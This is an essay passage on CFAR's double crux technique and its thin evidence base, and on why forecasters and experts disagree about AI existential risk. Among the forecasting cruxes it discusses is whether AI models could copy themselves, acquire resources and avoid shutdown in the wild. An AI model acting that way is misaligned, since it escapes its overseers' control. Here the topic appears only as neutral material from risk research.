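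People using double crux can at least check whether they have identified their cruxes correctly. Someone who calls C a crux for B is predicting that changing their mind about C would change their mind about B, so a pair can settle C and see whether either person's belief in B changes. A record of how often it doesn't would directly measure how well people know their own cruxes, but CFAR doesn't seem to have published one.

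### Whether the technique works

CFAR did collect handouts from its workshops. Participants paired off, looked for something they disagreed about, and tried double crux for about 20 minutes with staff nearby to help. In the discussion of Lewis's essay, Dan reported the answers of 124 people. Of these, 49 percent said they had found a double crux, and the average rating for the value of the conversation was 7.82 out of 10.

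| Participants | Number | Average value of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Did not clearly find one | 63 | 7.56 |
| Found a disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had difficulty finding a disagreement | 38 | 7.08 |

Having something to disagree about made twice as much difference to the ratings as finding a double crux. Of the 86 people who found a disagreement easily, 43 also found a double crux and gave an average rating of 8.35. The other 43 must have averaged about 7.93, less than half a point lower. There was no comparison group that talked without using the technique. The participants also judged for themselves whether they had found a double crux, right after a class on how to find one.

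That last weakness matters because Sabien had said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70 percent of disagreements, and would lean towards abandoning it at 10 to 25 percent. The reported 49 percent is in the upper range, but if half of those double cruxes were only strong considerations, as Lewis suspected, the true rate would be about 25 percent. Sabien also said he would drastically reduce his support if at least half of the people who had found double crux valuable in his presence later discovered that the benefit hadn't lasted.

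Lewis had a more basic doubt. He thought the benefits came from curiosity and a willingness to be wrong, and that double crux added nothing to these. Tyre says in *The Basic Double Crux pattern* that he half agrees, and he spends most of his training sessions on habits of this kind. Sabien answered that telling people to adopt good habits doesn't produce them, but he finds that the habits follow when he gives people cruxes to look for.

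CFAR tested double crux informally at one workshop. Tyre and a colleague, Lauren Lee, taught it to half the participants, while Sabien talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group then did noticeably better at resolving disagreements. Sabien gave no figures, and he noted that nobody had told the second group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. He called this a "non-central confound". But Tyre attributes more than half of the technique's power to being specific, so this confound could explain most of the difference.

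Lewis compared CFAR's evidence to testimonials from a chiropractor's happy patients. The instructors had developed the technique and benefited if it looked good, and the participants had often paid a lot to learn it. He thought the instructors should discount their own experience for the same reasons. He also offered 3-to-1 odds that CFAR would produce no peer-reviewed psychology research within two years. CFAR's handbook chapter, posted in July 2022, still says that double crux "has yet to receive formal study".

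*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, a LessWrong proposal from before the 2020 US election, describes how double crux could be tested. Participants recruited online would give credences for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researcher would pair those who disagreed most. One group would get no advice, a second would get general advice about cooperating and asking questions, and a third would take a short online course in double crux. Each pair would talk for at least half an hour and then give new credences, with more pay for greater accuracy.

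The study would mainly measure how much evidence each person gained, counting each doubling of their odds on the right answer as one bit. Someone who went from 20 percent to 50 percent on the right answer would have gained two bits, because their odds rose fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. The study would separately measure whether partners had moved closer together, because two people can easily agree on a wrong answer. Experienced users of double crux might also rate the conversations, to help determine whether a poor result came from the technique itself or from a course that failed to teach it.

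The pilot would have had about 30 people in each group, enough to detect only a large effect. If individual gains had a standard deviation of two bits, the groups' average gains would have to differ by about 0.86 bits to pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which means the double crux group's odds on the right answer would have to improve about 1.8 times as much as the other group's. The author promised to publish the data even if the result was negative, but no results seem to have appeared.

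No one seems to have published another controlled trial of double crux by late 2026. The Double Crux Bot's makers hoped user feedback would show whether it was useful, but they stopped hosting it in May 2025, and their announcement gives no results.

Researchers have paid more attention to adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with rival theories design a study together, than to double crux. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked whether the effort had been worth it for those who took part. Like two people doing double crux, the scientists look for a test that both sides will accept. But they only need to work out what each theory predicts, not why any of them came to believe it.

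## What the distinction explains about disagreement over AI risk

In *Public Positions and Private Guts*, Vaniver says the two kinds of belief matter partly because many important decisions depend on guesses about unsettled matters, such as whether bitcoin will beat other investments. He mentions existential risk only in the last sentence. He thinks it is "nearly impossible to reason correctly about existential risks" without private guts, and that people therefore need ways to tune their guts and communicate them.

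In 2020, Vaniver was more specific about the people who had prompted Salamon's talks. He explained that they didn't act on what they said about AI safety because "they don't feel it coming for real" in the way they might feel climate change coming. He had looked for examples a little different from this one, and chose the founder and the PhD student.

Vaniver's explanation concerns a gap within one person, who has an argument about AI but no gut feeling to match. But two people can each feel what they say about AI, act on it, and still disagree completely. Bringing both people's feelings into line with their arguments might only make them disagree more forcefully. Vaniver didn't use his distinction to explain such disputes, but a 2023 study gives some idea of how much of them it could explain.

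### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for worrying.

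The institute therefore brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for a longer discussion. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes.

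The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent.

Even that small movement owed little to the discussions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 report on the study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write that six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Only one cited a better understanding of a point directly relevant to the argument, how often other species had died out after humans arose.

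The participants did learn each other's arguments. In a closing survey, each side listed the three best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) unsolved and expected competition to make developers careless. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

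In Vaniver's terms, people learned the arguments as public positions without adopting the beliefs. This doesn't prove that the beliefs rested on something that can't be put into words, because someone can repeat an argument perfectly while thinking one of its steps is wrong.

### The search for a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute asked the forecasters to spend ten minutes on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four others. It wanted questions whose answers could be expected to change people's estimates the most, and most of these would resolve by 2030.

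One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, whose result was the median among all the pairs:

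| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a yes answer a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. The institute combined these into about 22 percent and calculated an expected gap of 21.5 points, although the rounded figures in the table give about 21.7. Either way, the question should close only about 5 percent of the disagreement. A yes would move the two further apart, while a no would bring them closer because Yael would worry less and Blake would hardly move.

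The result is less damaging to double crux than it sounds, because low estimates leave little room for expected movement. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to evidence that would take them to 1 percent, and at most a 1-in-500 chance to evidence that would take them to 50 percent. Evidence that strong might be a good crux in CFAR's sense and still score close to zero here. The institute calls events of this kind "red flags" and left them for later work.

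Another question would probably have widened the gap. It asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. Concerned participants would have found this very reassuring, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Each group found a change of mind among its own peers highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect participants' trust in their peers' reasoning than social pressure, but they couldn't separate the two.

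The groups came closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median forecasts were:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
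| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few percent of tasks could take a long time, that robotics would lag, and that people might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

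### How the near-term forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a check on the 2022 tournament from which it had recruited the sceptics. By then 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The report found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and domain experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

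Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. That alone doesn't show that the concerned side has better intuitions, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Accuracy also barely correlated with beliefs about existential risk. The check didn't cover the 2023 study, most of whose questions resolve in 2030. Both groups in that study already expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress wouldn't settle whether such systems would kill everyone.

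Forecasts for 2100 will resolve too late to train anyone's gut feelings. Short-term questions were supposed to be a substitute, but so far they haven't shown whose long-term judgement to trust.

### Three ways to read the stalemate

Differing private guts would explain why the participants could exchange arguments for weeks and barely change their views. The institute raises the possibility that "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" drove the forecasts. Sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The participants could easily state these starting points, but they couldn't convey their sense that one of them was the natural place to begin.

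The same stalemate could come from many small considerations, as Lewis would expect. In odds, the starting estimates of 25 percent and 0.1 percent are 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 333. Ten independent considerations would produce that difference if the concerned person thought each one favoured catastrophe about 1.8 times as strongly as the sceptic did. Neither would need to hold a strange view, and no single discovery would bring them together. The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different, which fits this reading. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

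The groups may also have disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes an implicit sense among machine learning researchers that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change until "overwhelming evidence" appears. In the study, sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants said that survival would require many things to go right. Each group treated a different outcome as the default and asked the other to prove every step of its case.

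The sceptics have good reason to distrust long theoretical arguments, because small doubts about each step of an informal argument add up. They said that real demonstrations would raise their estimates of the risk. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. That is a large increase, but the estimate would still be far below the concerned group's, so the burden of proof can't fully explain the disagreement.

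The study doesn't show which of these readings is right, partly because they overlap. A gut feeling may be the sum of many small considerations that someone has forgotten, and it may also determine which outcome they treat as the default. The institute asked for forecasts based on one question at a time, but it could have learned more by asking how people would respond to the answers to several questions at once. If many considerations caused the disagreement, the right combination of answers should bring the groups together, whereas a difference in gut feelings might remain. The study also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and GPT-4 had just come out.

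The study also did not test CFAR's technique, since nobody taught the participants double crux and no comparison group talked without looking for cruxes. The institute wanted cruxes to be events that an outsider could check by 2030, while Sabien would have had the participants look for whatever their own beliefs depended on, including values and memories. The participants were also arguing about a probability, but Tyre thinks double crux works best for people deciding what to do. Some of them may have disagreed less about what to do than about the probability. One sceptic thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

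Scientists who test rival theories together don't often convert each other either, even though they have experimental results to argue about. When Isch and colleagues asked such collaborators whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent of the answers reported some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent amounted to "it's complicated".

### Reasons given on a podcast

*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 working paper from the business school INSEAD, looks for the sources of disagreement in what people say. It uses several large language models to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, and sort their premises into four types: definitions, facts, claims about cause and effect, and moral claims.

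On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about causes, specifically how far people can design a complex system's behaviour and how far it emerges without anyone choosing it. On jobs, they disagreed about whether theories drawn from earlier technologies still apply. The paper found no significant moral disagreement on either subject and suggests both disputes reflect different views about the limits of human rationality.

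This partly agrees with the forecasting study, where the groups differed over whether advanced AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people would control it. But none of the four categories obviously covers a dispute about the burden of proof, meaning how much evidence a claim needs before anyone should act on it.

The method also covers only stated reasons, which guests on a popular podcast give to a very large audience. A guest who privately cared less about other people's survival would be unlikely to say so, and the models would show no moral disagreement. And if Nisbett and Wilson were right that people often don't know what causes their own judgments, even a candid guest could give reasons that had little to do with the belief. The paper therefore maps public positions on AI risk, and the private guts behind them may follow a quite different pattern.

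### Reasons left out

Sometimes a speaker knows the real reason and leaves it out. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who writes about AI policy, discussed doing this in December 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (Wiblin, 2025), presents him as expecting superintelligence within 20 years but opposing regulation of it for now.

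Ball said that in his public writing on one question, he had stressed innovation and the spread of the technology. He believed those arguments, but his motivation was a longer-term concern about power. He had written what would make sense to people at the time.

Ball's worry about power helped to cause his position, so it is a private gut by Vaniver's definition, even though Ball put it into words easily. Cases like this are why Duncan worried about the word "private". This one also shows how a public debate can miss the reasons behind someone's view. Refuting the argument about innovation might not have changed Ball's mind, because he would still have worried about power.

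According to one critic, Ball also said that he withholds some relevant beliefs because he isn't confident enough in them or can't justify them well enough. This is much closer to the startup founder's difficulty, because Ball lacked an argument he thought fit to publish. His concern about power was a reason he could explain, but he chose others that suited his readers.

The critic objected to both practices, while accepting that Ball hadn't lied. Readers assume that a writer's arguments are the ones that persuaded the writer, so they form a false idea of the writer's reasons, which the writer could have foreseen. They can't correct it because they don't know what is missing. The critic wanted writers to say what they are doing, by labelling a claim as a hunch, giving a probability, or admitting that an argument isn't their main reason.

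Some who replied thought this was naive. They argued that good communicators fit the message to the audience, that opponents judge public figures by their worst sentences, often out of context, and that a writer who voiced every unpopular belief might soon have no readers. Another person suggested a blanket disclaimer that one's public claims are meant to improve the debate and don't give one's full view. Someone answered that this disclaimer would usually be false, since people more often leave beliefs out because it is easy and safe than because they have calculated the effect.

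The remedy works better for the beliefs Ball couldn't justify than for the motive he left out. A writer can easily say "I suspect this, but I can't yet show it," and readers then know how much weight to give the claim. It is harder to admit "These are good arguments, but they aren't why I hold the view," because that encourages readers to discount arguments that may be sound. But someone trying to find out why experts disagree about AI needs the second admission more than the first.

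People who fear AI may also hold back out of embarrassment. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners notice a speaker's shame and take the concern less seriously as a result. Its advice to speak plainly also applies to someone who thinks only that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

### How far public argument can go

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, has distinguished his "inside view", based on his own reasoning, from his overall view, in which he also weighs historical comparisons and other people's judgement. Since 2010 his inside view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose most of their power. His overall view is more agnostic, and in that view he hasn't always considered this outcome probable.

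He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone and seemed to suspect that milder statements reflect what people can say in polite company. Muehlhauser thought that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies in poorly understood circumstances. If so, a cautious public statement may accurately report a cautious belief rather than hide a more alarming one.

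Muehlhauser wanted people who hold the stronger view to argue for it loudly and often, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he thought public argument "can only get us so far" while the evidence remained unclear, AI had automated so little of the economy and its failures had killed so few people. The sceptics in the forecasting study had likewise said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. Muehlhauser was writing while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, and public argument should become more persuasive as AI's effects become easier to see.

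He also credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the safety policies of AI companies, to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly out of public view. He added that public writing about AI risk had influenced many of them. A critic of this approach replied that if political will is what's missing, quiet policy work will stall until someone wins the argument in public. Another writer pointed out that people deliberating in private rely mostly on evidence and arguments they have heard in public. If everyone simplifies their public case to avoid attack, private discussions will start from those simplified versions.
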